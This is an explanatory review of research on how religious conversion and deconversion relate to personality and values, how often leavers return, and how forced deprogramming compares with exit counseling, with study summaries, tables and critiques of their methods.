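German data show how much such results depend on the choice of statistical model. *Big Five personality and religiosity* found that traits and church attendance influenced each other over twelve years. Lucas and Rohrer (2024) reanalyzed the same data, from 46,316 people, with several reasonable models in *On the robustness of reciprocal associations between personality and religiosity*. The effects were very small in both directions, and none held up in every model.

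Studies of other characteristics have found similar results. *Unpacking the Relationship Between Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Religiosity in Poland*, a six-wave panel study, found that religiosity and authoritarianism were linked across people, but found no sign that a change in one led to a change in the other. Entringer, Lenhausen and colleagues (2024), in *No Evidence for Transactional Effects Between Religiosity and Self-Esteem*, found no sign in a secular country that religiosity and self-esteem affect each other, although the Slovak converts remembered gaining self-esteem.

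So religion seems to do little to adults' traits from one survey to the next, and something else must explain most of the difference between religious and non-religious people. Adults may choose a religion that suits them, but it's also possible that agreeable children are more willing to keep going to their parents' church, or that the same upbringing makes people both religious and agreeable. Most people in these panels also never converted. Their religiosity rose and fell slightly, and a dramatic conversion could have effects that such small changes don't.

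### Mild conversions and dramatic ones

All three prospective studies counted anyone who reported a new affiliation as a convert. This definition includes both a woman who gave up her career to become a missionary and a man who began marking "Protestant" on surveys after marrying a Protestant. Someone who believes that real conversions transform people could reasonably object that most of the converts in these studies were like the man.

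Averages would hide dramatic changes in a small share of converts. If 18 of the 181 Dutch converts had each become calmer by one standard deviation and the other 163 hadn't changed, average calmness would have risen by only 0.1 standard deviations. The Hong Kong researchers partly addressed this problem by counting the people who had changed by half a standard deviation or more, but their 46 converts may include only two or three dramatic cases.

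*The zeal of the convert revisited* (2021) provides independent evidence that typical converts are rather mild. It found that converts tend to be less committed to their religion than lifelong members, and that they keep some norms from their childhood religion alongside the new ones. People who grew up in strict denominations and then switched were an exception, and were more zealous than lifelong members.

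Two studies come closer to dramatic conversion, though neither followed adult converts. In *Longitudinal study of religious and spiritual transformation in adolescents*, Schnitker, Felke and colleagues (2014) assessed teenagers before a religious summer camp and again a year later. According to Hui and colleagues, those who reported a spiritual transformation later improved in patience, gratitude, sense of responsibility, self-esteem and satisfaction with life. Many of them were recommitting to a faith they already had, and teenagers change quickly anyway.

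The other study is more recent, and its results are less positive. Chen, Wilkinson and Cowden used a survey that followed more than 10,000 Americans for fourteen years from adolescence (reported in Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals the double-edge sword of transformative spiritual experiences*). In late adolescence, about 17% said that they had once had a religious or spiritual experience that changed their life. By early adulthood, this group was more likely than the others to vote and volunteer, but also lonelier and more likely to have a diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder.

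Selection could explain much of this. The people who reported such an experience already tended to have poorer families, worse relationships with their parents and more depressive symptoms, and to pray and go to church more. The researchers adjusted for many of these differences, but people who were already vulnerable may also have been more likely to call an experience life-changing. The survey asked only one question about the experience, so nobody knows how many of them had converted. Still, the volunteering fits with the rise in benevolence in Hong Kong, and the loneliness is hard to reconcile with William James's picture of conversion as healing a divided self.

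Self-report is a problem in studies of both dramatic and mild conversions. Participants in all three prospective studies rated their own traits, so the Dutch decline in agreeableness might only mean that converts had started to judge themselves by a higher standard. The benevolence scores in Hong Kong may be too high, because new Christians learn that they ought to care about helping others and may say so on a questionnaire before it affects what they do.

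Newer research follows people for longer. *Characteristics, Predictors and Outcomes of Religious Deconversion* (2026) draws on two decades of research in Germany and the United States. Its longitudinal part covers 502 people, measured about eight years before and eight years after some of them left the religion they grew up in. *Empirical approach to conversion as a process* (2025) describes follow-up research with Iraqi refugees in Finland who had converted from Islam to Christianity, and whom researchers first interviewed in 2017 and 2018. They changed religion in a new country while many depended on an asylum decision, so their conversions were probably far from mild. But the interviews began after the conversions, so they can't show what the refugees' traits or values were before.

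## What do people keep after they leave a religion?

Many people who leave a religion still resemble believers in ways that people who never had one don't. Psychologists call this religious residue. They look for it by comparing people who are religious now, people who used to be, and people who never were. On many measures, the average for former believers falls between those of the other two groups.

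*Religious residue* (Van Tongeren, DeWall and colleagues, 2021) began with a survey of 3,071 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Hong Kong, about 21% of whom used to be religious. Participants reported their beliefs, their attitudes to God, how helpful they were to others, and whether they would rather see everyone in a group do well or come out ahead themselves. Young (2020), in *People who have lost their religion show "residues" of religious past*, reports that in all three places current believers scored highest on several of these measures, followed by former believers and then people who had never been religious.

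People may exaggerate how helpful they are, so the second study let 1,626 participants donate part of their payment to Save the Children and spend five to fifteen extra minutes on another survey. Former believers gave less money than current believers but more than people who had never been religious. They did not fall between the two groups in how much time they gave. Among those who volunteered, current believers gave more minutes than both other groups.

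Young objects that participants had to state their religious identity first, which may have put current and former believers in a charitable mood. Van Tongeren thinks this is unlikely because participants answered so many other questions. But even if Young is right, a former believer who gives more after a reminder of religion has kept some disposition to give, which would then be closer to suppressed than overwritten.

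The third study used the same New Zealand panel as Stronge and colleagues. Religious people were about twice as likely as others to volunteer. In any given year, participants were also much more likely to leave their religion and keep volunteering than to leave and stop. Most volunteers of any kind may carry on from one year to the next, so this is not necessarily strong evidence of residue. If 85% of all volunteers carry on, we would expect about 85 of every 100 who leave their religion to do the same, even if religion had no lasting effect on them. A more informative test would be whether former believers keep volunteering for longer than volunteers who never believed.

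People who leave a religion seem to lose some of the habit of giving. *Philanthropic Giving and Volunteering Among Religious Disaffiliates* used a large American survey to study people who were religious at sixteen but later left. They gave less to charity than people who had stayed religious, and were less likely to have volunteered recently.

### How much of the gap is left?

Schwadel and colleagues' study of young Americans, discussed earlier for its results on people who joined a religion, focused mainly on those who left one. Participants were adolescents at the first survey and in their mid-to-late twenties at the last, ten or eleven years later. Leavers valued security, conformity and tradition less than the consistently religious did, but more than the consistently nonreligious. On benevolence, they didn't differ significantly from the nonreligious.

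Leavers also put more weight than the never-religious on self-direction, hedonism and achievement, according to the University of Nebraska–Lincoln. The researchers suspect that leavers were enjoying freedoms their religion had restricted, though they say this is speculation. Valuing both self-direction and conformity is odd, because the two are on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle of values. Perhaps some leavers kept the old rules while others rebelled against them.

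In an article for The Conversation, the researchers write that leavers' morals and values are more like those of religious Americans than like those of other nonreligious Americans. The abstract of Schwadel and colleagues makes a weaker claim, that on conservation values leavers are closer to believers than the never-religious are. That would be true even if leavers had kept only a twentieth of the difference. A more useful figure is the share of the gap that remains:

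share remaining = (former believers − never religious) / (current believers − never religious)

A share of 1 means former believers score the same as current ones, and 0 means they score the same as people who never believed. Saroglou, Karim and Day (2020), in *Personality and values of deconverts*, give the averages needed to calculate this share for 372 adults in Belgium. Both current and former believers grew up with a religious education, and the former believers said they no longer believed in God. Scores run from 1 to 6.

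| Value | Current believers | Former believers | Never religious | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | 3.66 | 2.36 | 2.25 | 8% |
| Conformity | 3.50 | 3.05 | 2.94 | 20% |
| Security | 4.22 | 4.05 | 3.87 | 51% |
| Benevolence | 5.31 | 5.23 | 5.12 | 58% |
| Universalism | 5.11 | 5.11 | 5.16 | Hardly any gap |
| Self-direction | 4.39 | 4.60 | 4.62 | 9% |
| Stimulation | 3.22 | 3.46 | 3.62 | 40% |
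| Hedonism | 4.31 | 4.61 | 4.87 | 46% |
| Achievement | 3.25 | 3.49 | 3.52 | 11% |
| Power | 2.37 | 2.32 | 2.61 | Over 100% |

Current believers score 1.41 points higher on tradition than people who never believed, while former believers score only 0.11 points higher. Former believers therefore keep about 8% of the gap, though given the size of the groups, the true share could be anything from zero to about a fifth. Some of the drop is true by definition, since the questions about tradition are partly about religion.

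On conformity and benevolence, former believers are again 0.11 points above the never-religious. This is a larger share of the gap between believers and the never-religious only because the gap is smaller for these values. The 0.11-point difference is not statistically significant in any of these three cases, so the 58% for benevolence is much less impressive than it looks.

Age explains some of the other results. The current believers were 40 on average, the former believers 32 and the never-religious 25. If people care less about pleasure as they get older, age alone would put the former believers in the middle on hedonism. When Saroglou and colleagues adjusted for age and gender, the groups still differed reliably only on tradition, conformity and benevolence. Former believers resembled the never-religious on tradition and conformity. They were closer to believers on benevolence, and the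 researchers attributed this to their religious education.

This is nearly the reverse of the American result, where leavers kept some of their conformity and tradition but did not clearly keep any benevolence. The two studies defined leavers differently. The Belgians had stopped believing in God, whereas the young Americans had only stopped identifying with a religion. Belgium is also traditionally Catholic, and the American residue was smaller and less consistent among former Catholics and mainline Protestants than among former evangelicals. However, the Belgian sample was weak. Recruitment began with one researcher's acquaintances, most participants were women, and about half were students.

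### Hell and the devil

*To Hell With the Devil* (Van Tongeren, Brady and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 925 people, found that former believers were still more inclined to believe in hell and the devil than people who had never been religious. This held even for former believers who no longer believed in God.

The difference between former believers and people who were never religious is small. *Can't Escape Hell* (Casper, Swanson and colleagues, 2023), a student poster with the same number of participants and four of the same researchers, reports average scores for negative religious beliefs of 3.42 among religious people, 2.07 among former believers and 1.87 among people who were never religious. About 13% of the gap between the religious and the never religious therefore remains among former believers, which is less than a quarter of a standard deviation.

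This average more likely comes from many former believers giving hell slightly more credence than they would have if they had never been religious, rather than from a minority who still believe in it firmly. If about one in eight still believed in hell as firmly as the religious do, and the others had dropped the belief completely, the average would be the same, but the scores would be spread widely, with a standard deviation of about 1.05. The actual standard deviation was 0.86, slightly smaller than among the never-religious.

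People with more of these beliefs were also more superstitious, saw more patterns where there were none, and were more likely to do things that religions forbid. The last finding is surprising if lingering belief in hell makes people fear punishment. The survey measured what people believe, so it could miss someone who firmly rejects hell but still panics about it at night. Some former white supremacists similarly report racist thoughts they don't want.

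### What leavers were like before they left

Most of these comparisons assume that former believers used to be like the people who are still religious. Hui, Cheung and colleagues (2018) could check this in *Psychological changes during faith exit* because they surveyed people before they left. The team, which also studied the 46 Hong Kong converts, followed 632 Chinese Protestants for three years, during which 188 (30%) left their faith. Of these, 82% became nonbelievers and a few became Catholics, Buddhists or Taoists, according to *What are the psychological effects of losing your religion?* (Jarrett, 2018). The 30% exit rate is high, but most participants were students, and some may not have been very attached to their church.

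People who later left their religion already cared less about conformity, tradition and benevolence than those who stayed, and more about self-direction, hedonism and power. They were also less trusting and less emotionally stable. Overall, their beliefs and values looked more like those of nonbelievers in other studies than like those of believers.

Leaving itself then changed surprisingly little. Compared with people who stayed, leavers came to value stimulation more and believe more strongly in fate, and they lost more of their belief that religion is a good thing. Their other values, beliefs and traits changed no differently from those of stayers, although the Dutch leavers described earlier had shown small changes in traits.

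The 188 people who left didn't come to value tradition and benevolence less, or achievement more, to any greater extent than the people who stayed. Leaving therefore didn't simply reverse the changes in the Hong Kong converts, who had come to value tradition and benevolence more and achievement less. Emotionally, about half of the leavers improved at first and the other half got worse, whereas the converts' stress and anxiety had fallen on average. People with a poor quality of life before leaving were at greater risk of getting worse, while extraverted people with more psychological resources tended to do better. Leavers' sleep improved on average, and by more than stayers' sleep did.

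Given the findings at the first survey, comparing leavers with current believers, as the Belgian table does, can make leaving look like a much bigger change than it was. Suppose the former believers in Belgium had never been as traditional as the believers who stayed, and had scored 3.0 on tradition when they were religious. They would then have lost 0.64 points since, about half of the 1.30 that the table suggests.

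It can also make religion seem to have left a residue when it didn't. Someone who was always moderately traditional, and would have been so in any family, will still be in the middle after leaving a church. Hui and colleagues favor another possibility, that values start to change long before people leave. A woman might care less about obedience at nineteen, stop believing at twenty-three and drop the label at twenty-six. A three-year study would measure only the end of this change, so leaving her religion would wrongly appear to have hardly affected her values.

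*Psychological predictors of Chinese Christians' church attendance*, which followed 932 Christians, also found that churchgoers who later stopped attending were already less extraverted, less conscientious and more intellectually curious than those who kept going. In Hui and colleagues' sample, low emotional stability was the only Big Five trait that predicted leaving the faith altogether, so it isn't clear which traits matter.

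### Why anything would remain

In *Here’s How Religion Imprints Us Even When We Walk Away*, Van Tongeren suggests three reasons why religion still influences people after they leave it. The John Templeton Foundation, which published the piece, helped fund his research. Religion gives people a way of understanding the world that is hard to give up. It also gives them habits, and some of his friends who are no longer religious still pause before a meal as though somebody were about to say a blessing. Many people who leave also keep the same family and friends, so they still go to religious events and use religious language.

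These explanations lead to different predictions. If Martin says grace out of habit, he should do it mostly at a table like the one he grew up with, and less after a few years of eating at his desk. If he behaves like a member because his friends are members, moving to another city should change him quickly. If he has kept a way of thinking, moving should change him little. Researchers have mostly not separated the three explanations. In *No Longer Religious, but Still Spending Money Religiously*, DeWall and Van Tongeren found that former believers were more drawn to religious products than people who had never been religious, which they attribute to rituals and community. The strong residue in former evangelicals fits all three explanations, because evangelicals tend to take part more and hear more of their religion's message.

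Another possibility is that many leavers haven't left completely. According to Pew Research Center (2024), most Americans without a religious affiliation believe in God or another higher power, though few go to services regularly. Some people stopped calling themselves evangelical after the 2016 election but still believed in God. Calling their belief residue would be strange, since they never rejected it. *New research shows God-believing ‘nones’ align closely with religious Americans* (Gayman, 2026) describes a study by Schwadel in which unaffiliated people who believe in God were far more likely than other unaffiliated people to share religious Americans' policy preferences. A sample that mixes these believers with atheists would show a middle position on average, even if the atheists had kept nothing from their religion.

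Incomplete leaving can't fully explain what people keep, though. The Belgian leavers had all stopped believing in God, yet they rated spirituality as more important than the never-religious did. The 2024 study also found lingering belief in hell among people who didn't believe in God.

The samples also include many people who had little to give up. *Morality, Spirituality, and Residual Religion* (2026), a poster based on 1,304 American adults, found that only 20% of former believers remembered having been deeply committed. People may play down a commitment they have since rejected, but if the figure is roughly right, the average residue is a poor guide to someone like Martin. Residue could be much larger in people who once built their lives around their religion.

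The surrounding culture may matter too. Research by Gervais and colleagues, quoted in Bownds's *Belief in belief, like religion, is a cross-cultural human universal* (2025), found that even atheists in nonreligious societies intuitively prefer religious belief to atheism. A former Catholic who feels uneasy about atheism may therefore have picked up the feeling from the country she lives in. Culture can't easily explain differences between former believers and never-religious people in the same country, unless the two groups grew up in different places or social circles, as they often do. But because religion also influences people who never believed, comparing leavers with them may understate its effect on both groups.

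Politics is an exception to the usual pattern, in which leavers stay partway between religious and nonreligious people. In *Religious Dones Become More Politically Liberal After Leaving Religion* (2025), Van Tongeren, Hardy and colleagues combined eight samples with 11,017 people from the United States, the Netherlands and Hong Kong. In the pooled adult samples, leavers were more liberal than both religious and nonreligious people, and in the two samples of young people they were about as liberal as the never-religious. Petrova (2025) reports in *Study finds a shift toward liberal politics after leaving religion* that in the sample where the researchers could test the order of events, people tended to leave first and become more liberal afterwards.

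One of those youth samples came from the National Study of Youth and Religion, the same survey in which Schwadel and colleagues had found residue in values. So a group of young adults can adopt the politics of the never-religious while still caring more about conformity and tradition than the never-religious do. Politics may change faster because new friends notice how someone votes but not how he feels about obedience. A single question about being liberal or conservative may also be too crude to detect any residue in politics.

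### Does residue fade?

The best evidence that people keep some of their religious values after leaving comes from research on moral judgments. *Religious Identity and Morality* (2021) examined five "moral foundations", which are concerns about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In two samples, of 312 and 957 people, former believers generally fell between current believers and people who had never been religious. The third study used four waves of data on 2,071 young Americans and suggested that the remaining influence of religion may fade. In The Conversation, members of the research team say that former believers' morals and values come to resemble those of never-religious people as time passes.

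Comparing people who left at different times can't show whether residue fades, because participants in the youth survey are all roughly the same age. Suppose two 26-year-olds grew up in the same church. One left ten years ago, after sixteen years as a member, and the other left two years ago, after twenty-four. If the first has less residue, it may have faded, or he may have had less to begin with because he spent less time in the church. A larger sample of 26-year-olds wouldn't separate these explanations, because years inside and years outside would still add up to 26. Researchers would have to measure the same people repeatedly after they left.

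Newer studies haven't confirmed that residue fades gradually. In the 2025 study of politics, young Americans who had left long ago were no more liberal than those who had left recently, so the shift toward liberal views seems to happen when people leave and then stop.

The 2026 poster tested whether residue fades and found no residue. Believers, former believers and people who had never been religious didn't differ significantly on a questionnaire about cooperative morality, which covers duties to family and respect for authority. This is only limited evidence against residue, because if believers and the never-religious score alike, former believers have no difference to retain. The result for spiritual well-being is stronger evidence. Religious participants felt that their lives were closer to their spiritual ideals, and former believers didn't differ significantly from people who had never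 been religious.

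## How often do converts drop out, and how often do leavers return to their childhood religion?

Someone who drops a religion they converted to, or returns to the childhood religion they left, may have changed deeply both times. But if most leavers drifted back easily, that would suggest that much of their old commitment had survived.

Most figures on religious change come from surveys that ask people which religion they grew up in and which they have now. Pew Research Center asked 36,908 American adults in 2023 and 2024. *Why Do Some Americans Leave Their Religion While Others Stay?* (Alper, Tevington and colleagues, 2025) reports that 35% had moved away from the religion of their youth, 56% still identified with it, and 9% had no religion then or now. In a follow-up survey, 46% of those who had switched said they did so as children or teenagers, so many of these changes happened before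 adulthood.

This method can't detect people who changed their religious affiliation and later changed back. If Martin went back to his congregation at fifty, a survey at sixty would count him as a lifelong member. A woman who grew up without religion, became a Catholic at twenty-five and gave it up at thirty would count as someone who had never had a religion.

For *Faith in Flux* (2009), Pew Research Center asked 973 people who belonged to their childhood faith whether they had ever had a different one. About 16% had, or 9% of all American adults. Another 44% of adults belonged to a different faith from the one they grew up in, counting moves between Protestant families such as Baptist and Methodist. So about 53% of adults had changed faith at some point, and roughly one in six of them had returned to their childhood faith. Given the margin of error, the true share who returned could be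 anything from about 12% to 21%.

### Converts who move on

To calculate a lapse rate, researchers would have to follow a group of converts from the time they joined. In its 2009 survey, Pew instead asked people who had a new religion how many times they had changed. Among those who grew up without a religion and now had one, 53% had changed at least twice, as had 54% of former Catholics who had become Protestants.

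The share of converts who drop out could be higher or lower than half. Pew treated atheist, agnostic and "nothing in particular" as separate categories, so a former atheist who called herself agnostic before becoming a Baptist counted as changing twice, though she had converted only once. This makes converts look less settled than they are. But everyone in these two groups had a religion when Pew interviewed them, so the figures leave out converts who had given up religion.

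Lapse rates probably also depend on why people joined. The University of Notre Dame's *Religious Conversion and Switching*, a bibliography with abstracts, describes a 1995 study of 500 Americans in their thirties and early forties who grew up Presbyterian. Those who had switched denominations were more involved in church than those who hadn't, especially if they switched because they were unhappy with their old church. People who switched because they married or moved tended to stay within mainline Protestantism. But the abstract doesn't give the length of time the switchers stayed in their new churches.

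One panel study, the National Study of Youth and Religion, followed people after they returned to religion. It surveyed more than 3,000 American teenagers four times between 2002 and 2013. *The Tides of Religion* (Cranney, Dyer and colleagues, 2024) reports that 14% left religion between the first two surveys, and 40% of those leavers had returned by the third. By the fourth survey, only 51% of the returners were still religious, even though most had gone back to a familiar faith, which should have made it easier to stay. Older converts may well be more likely to stay, since people rarely change religion after fifty.

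### Moving in and out of "no religion"

Some of this movement may not involve any real change. *Secular and Liminal* (Lim, MacGregor and Putnam, 2010) used a survey that asked the same Americans about their religion in 2006 and again in 2007. More than 30% of those who chose "nothing in particular" the first time named a religion a year later. A similar number moved the other way, so the share with no religion hardly changed. By comparison, 86% of Protestants and 92% of Catholics gave the same answer both times.

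Few of the people who moved between a religion and no religion said that anything else had changed. Of those who went from no religion to a religion, 15% reported a change in their beliefs or practices over the past year, and 7.6% said they had become more religious. Of those who went from a religion to none, 8% reported a change and 2% said they had become less religious.

Lim and colleagues then checked two other panels, with these results:

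| Panel | Time between interviews | "No religion" both times | "No religion" only once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faith Matters, 2006–2007 | 1 year | 9.6% | 9.4% |
| General Social Survey, 2006–2008 | 2 years | 10.8% | 10.4% |
| American National Election Studies, 1992–1996 | 2 years, or 4 for some | 8% | 9.7% |

The last column hardly varies, but if these people were really converting and deconverting, there should be more of them after two years than after one. Lim and colleagues estimate that probably far fewer than 10% of the people who changed their answer had truly switched. They call the rest "liminal", meaning halfway in and halfway out of a religion. More than 80% of this group had some belief in God, and 41% went to services at least several times a year, but most didn't consider religion very important to who they were. Being liminal doesn't look like a brief stage on the way out of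 religion, since the group wasn't especially young and 58% said their attendance had stayed about the same for five years.

*Religious Ambivalence, Liminality, and the Increase of No Religious Preference* (2017), which covers 2006 to 2014, also found that many people who report no religion in one interview name one in another. An analysis quoted by Big Think found that a third of people raised without a religion were liminal as adults, meaning they switched between naming a religion and naming none. A quarter were consistently religious, which leaves about four in ten who were consistently nonreligious. In Pew's single survey, 73% of people raised without a religion had none as adults. The samples differ, but some of that 73% would probably have named a religion if Pew had asked them again a year later.

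### How many leavers come back?

Single surveys therefore miss real returns, while repeated surveys can count people as returning who never really left. Both problems make the four recent return rates that Cranney and colleagues collected hard to interpret. They wrote their review for Brigham Young University's Wheatley Institute, which aims to strengthen religion. Two of the rates come from large national surveys that other researchers also use, but the rate for Utah and Arizona comes from a Brigham Young project, and a member of the review team collected the 2023 data.

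| Sample | What counted as a return | Share of leavers who returned |
|---|---|---|
| Over 15,000 American adolescents | Religiosity fell to a low level, then recovered by early adulthood | 17.4% |
| About 1,300 young people in Utah and Arizona | Dropped their affiliation, then had one again two years later | 19% |
| Over 3,000 American teenagers | Left, came back, and were still religious at the next survey | 20% |
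| 2,030 American adults in 2023 | Remembered leaving and coming back | 27% |

The rates look similar partly because the definitions differ. The third would be 40% if it included everyone who came back, even briefly. The second is based on only about twenty returners, and it is lower than the share of "nothing in particular" respondents who named a religion just one year later in the study by Lim and colleagues, so many of those twenty may have changed only their answer. The first is probably the most reliable, because it counted only people whose religiosity fell and then recovered, not those who only changed their label.

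Three of the four studies stopped when participants were still young, and some of those who had left will return later. But the 2023 survey included adults of all ages and found that only about a quarter of leavers had returned. Even counting later returns, most leavers don't seem to go back, unless many people forget a period away from religion.

Older research found much higher rates of return. A 1980 study by David Roozen, also in the University of Notre Dame bibliography, estimated that up to 80% of church dropouts became active again, depending on the age at which they had dropped out. Cranney and colleagues think the rate has really fallen since then, and they may be right. However, Roozen counted anyone who hadn't attended services for two years as a dropout, so his returners would have included people who never doubted their faith, such as a Methodist who stayed home with small children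 and later came back.

Nearly all of this evidence is American, and people in other countries leave their childhood faith at very different rates. The Washington Times (2025), citing a Pew study of 36 countries, reports that half of South Korean adults have left theirs. American return rates may not apply there.

### Who comes back?

In *Religious Affiliation and the Family* (1991), the sociologists John Wilson and Sharon Sandomirsky studied 866 Americans who had no religious affiliation when surveyed in high school in 1965–66 and were surveyed again in 1979, at about age thirty. Many had joined a church by then. Marriage and children helped explain who joined, and both mattered more for women than for men. Some of these students may never have had a religion, so those who joined a church were not necessarily returning to one.

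By the early 1990s, most sociologists thought that people returned to religion because of marriage, having children within marriage, and a warm relationship with their parents. But Stolzenberg, Blair-Loy and Waite (1995), who followed members of the high school class of 1972 to age 32, found that the effect of children on church membership depended on the ages of both the children and the parent. Divorce and living together unmarried also affected membership, often differently for men and women.

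Younger generations follow this pattern only in part. In *Family Formation and Returning to Institutional Religion in Young Adulthood*, Uecker, Mayrl and Stroope (2016) used the adolescent survey in the first row of the table above and found that most people who had left did not return to regular attendance, whatever their family situation. Cranney and colleagues report from the same study that marriage now matters less than parenthood, and that parents are most likely to return when their children are of school age. Single parents were the most likely to return to weekly services, which researchers in 1990 would not have expected, but only about a third of them did.

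People's attachment to religion is also related to their spouse's religion. Lim and colleagues found that people who said "no religion" in both interviews were more likely than liminal people to have a nonreligious spouse and nonreligious children. It is unclear which causes which. A religious husband may keep his wife loosely attached to a church, or a woman who is still loosely attached may be more willing to marry a religious man.

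People with a strong religious upbringing are more likely to belong to their childhood religion as adults. Alper and colleagues report that 82% of those from highly religious households do, compared with 47% of those from the least religious ones. These percentages combine people who never left with people who came back, so they can't show whether a strong upbringing makes return more likely. Parents' reactions may also matter. A 35-year study of families, cited by Cranney and colleagues, found that when children returned to the family faith, their parents had almost always been patient and supportive. To know how much patience helps, we would also need to know how many patient parents have children who stayed away.

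Age is the hardest of these influences to isolate. Among Americans raised without a religion, 46% of those aged 65 and over now have one, compared with 20% of those under 30. Older people have had more time to join a religion, but they also belong to a different generation, which includes Wilson and Sandomirsky's students. Today's young adults may never join at the same rate, even as they age.

### Belief or circumstances?

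Some people return to their childhood religion when their children start school, which suggests that old beliefs don't simply resurface with time. These parents may want religious teaching for their children, babysitting, or the company of other parents. Single parents especially need practical help.

Yet circumstances can't be the whole explanation. According to Cranney and colleagues, parenthood draws people to church most strongly if they grew up religious and then left. Parents without that background would benefit just as much from the babysitting. Something from childhood must therefore make church more attractive to former members, though not necessarily belief. They may know the hymns, feel at home in the building, or have a mother who wants to see her grandchild baptized.

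Research on people who return to their childhood religion has mostly measured attendance and affiliation, so it rarely shows whether their belief came back, and even more rarely whether their old values did. The Dutch converts described earlier went to church more as they approached conversion, but they didn't believe more strongly in God. People who return for their children's sake might also attend more without believing more. Whether belief came back is hardly a question for liminal people, because most of them believed in God even when they said they had no religion.

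People who return often mention spiritual experiences. Cranney and colleagues describe a collection of 100 stories from people who had gone back to the Latter-day Saint church. These stories have the same weakness as conversion stories, because the tellers have rejoined a community that expects God to play a part.

*Latter-day Saint Trends in the United States*, published by BYU Studies, reports a survey of people who had grown up in that church and no longer identified with it. The survey asked those who seldom or never attended services what might lead them to commit to a congregation of any faith again. Overall, 36% said it was never going to happen. The researchers also sorted the leavers into four groups by their beliefs and their attitudes to religion. In the group that had kept the most faith, only 19% ruled out recommitting, compared with 79% in the group that had rejected religion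 most completely.

This suggests that return is mainly open to people who kept some of their belief, and that family and friends influence whether they act on it. But the leavers with the most remaining faith cited God more often than family. Among them, 58% said they might recommit if God told them to in some significant way, 23% if their spouse wanted to go, and 13% if their child did. They may be underestimating their children's influence, since parents in the panel studies often went back when their children reached school age.

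## Does forcing someone out of a cult work better than persuading them?

Most people who change religion do so without anyone arranging it. In the 1970s, however, some parents hired deprogrammers to force their grown children out of cults. Later, parents mostly hired exit counselors, who talk only with people who are free to leave the conversation.

About six in ten forced deprogrammings ended with the member leaving the group. But no controlled study seems to have compared deprogramming with exit counseling, or either one with doing nothing, and many members of these groups left without any help.

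### Five days with a Hare Krishna devotee

In *Deprogramming: A Case Study*, Dubrow-Eichel (1990) describes the deprogramming of a 22-year-old he calls Ken, who had been a full-time Hare Krishna devotee for three years. In April 1984, as Ken left his aunt's house, a rented car pulled up with his mother inside. He twice refused to get in, but complied after four men got out.

They drove him to a house near Philadelphia and sat with him in a bedroom, with a guard outside. They said he could eat and sleep as much as he wanted, and could go back to his temple if he still believed after a week. Ken agreed to stay for at least a day.

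The team, which included former devotees, began by asking about the temples he had visited. Then the team's leader read to him from a binder of documents, many of them the movement's own, and pointed out contradictions. For example, the movement's founder had called anyone who claimed to be God a "dog", but also said that his followers should respect him as much as God. By the second night Ken had given up the lock of hair that marked him as a devotee, and he tearfully thanked his mother. The team planned to spend the remaining days discussing other totalitarian movements, so that he could see his experience as part of a pattern. After a deprogramming, many people also spent several weeks at a rehabilitation center with others who had just left a group.

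Dubrow-Eichel, who wasn't there for the pickup, saw no further coercion. In *Exit Counseling and the Decline of Deprogramming*, Kent and Szimhart (2002) cite this case to argue that scholars have exaggerated how violent deprogramming was. But when Ken agreed to stay, four men had already come for him and a guard sat outside his door, so he may not have felt free to refuse. Both accounts also come from people close to the practice, since Szimhart used to be a deprogrammer and Dubrow-Eichel counseled former cult members.

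Other deprogrammings were rougher. Ted Patrick, who coined the word in 1971, kept pushing members with questions they couldn't answer. The International Cultic Studies Association, which is critical of cults, concedes in *Deprogramming* that former members have described handcuffs, weapons and sexual abuse, though it says such cases were a minority. Nobody knows how large that minority was. Some of the evidence was also fake. A manual circulated in 1976 and 1977 told deprogrammers to deprive members of food and sleep and to have sex with them. The American Civil Liberties Union believed it was genuine, but later evidence pointed to Scientology as the source.

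Ken's case also shows how hard it is to tell what a deprogramming achieved. In the car, he said he already had doubts and was thinking of moving out of the temple for a while. This could have been a ploy to get released, but he later told his mother that part of him had wanted to leave for some time but couldn't. The team leader was confident that Ken wasn't pretending because he believed nobody had fooled him in his last fifty cases, but he would have known someone had fooled him only if he caught them or they later went back.

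### Why exit counseling took over

In exit counseling, the member can end the conversation at any time. According to Kent and Szimhart, a parent or spouse usually contacts the counselor, who learns about the group and often spends two days or more preparing the family. The family then has to persuade the member to meet the counselor. If the member agrees, they talk for up to three or four days about the group's leader, its history and the ways groups influence people. A former member often takes part, partly to show that people can leave and be fine.

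Some meetings are less open than this. Some counselors strike up a conversation with the member at a party without saying who they are. Others arrive shortly after the family has announced the meeting. The member can still walk out, but has had little chance to decide beforehand whether to take part.

Court rulings were a major reason for the change. In the mid-1970s, American judges often gave parents temporary legal control of adult children who had joined new religions. In 1977 a California appeals court threw out such orders in *Katz v. Superior Court*, and judges elsewhere became more cautious. *The Fact Pattern behind the Deprogramming Controversy* reports that most of the recent decisions at the time held that the government could not force deprogramming on unwilling people.

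Deprogrammers who acted without a court order risked kidnapping charges, but some juries were lenient. A Denver jury acquitted two deprogrammers, apparently because it thought they were trying to save a woman from something worse. Szimhart won his own criminal case in 1993, after a failed deprogramming in Idaho.

Civil suits were more dangerous to deprogrammers than criminal charges. In 1991 a mother hired the deprogrammer Rick Ross to get her adult son, Jason Scott, out of his group. The attempt failed. Ross avoided a criminal conviction, but Scott sued him, his team and the Cult Awareness Network, whose contact person had given the mother Ross's name. Scott won, and the network went bankrupt. Kent and Szimhart think this almost certainly ended illegal deprogramming in North America. However, Dubrow-Eichel had described forced deprogrammings as rare in 1990, so the practice was already disappearing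 before the verdict.

Many deprogrammers also had ethical doubts, and some had trained as psychologists or social workers and could have lost their professional standing. By the 1980s and 1990s, some members had belonged to their groups for decades, and a few intense days were less likely to work on them. *Ethical Standards for Thought Reform Consultants* (Giambalvo, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) made the break with forced deprogramming official for the exit counselors who signed up to it. It requires a counselor to stop at once if anyone physically restrains the member or prevents them from leaving, unless there is legal permission.

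Most of these reasons would have applied even if deprogramming had been better at getting people out, so the switch to exit counseling is weak evidence that counseling works better.

### How often did deprogramming succeed?

In 1982 the psychologist Michael Langone carried out the best-known survey by printing a questionnaire in a newspaper for people worried about cults. About 1,500 parents of members received the paper, and 94 replied. Their children had joined at an average age of about 21, about three-quarters of them in one of five groups: the Unification Church, the Hare Krishnas, The Way, Scientology or Divine Light Mission.

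The parents reported 62 forced deprogrammings, which took an average of eight and a half days. In 23 cases (37%), the son or daughter went back to the group. Six of those 23 later left on their own, and the other 17 were still members.

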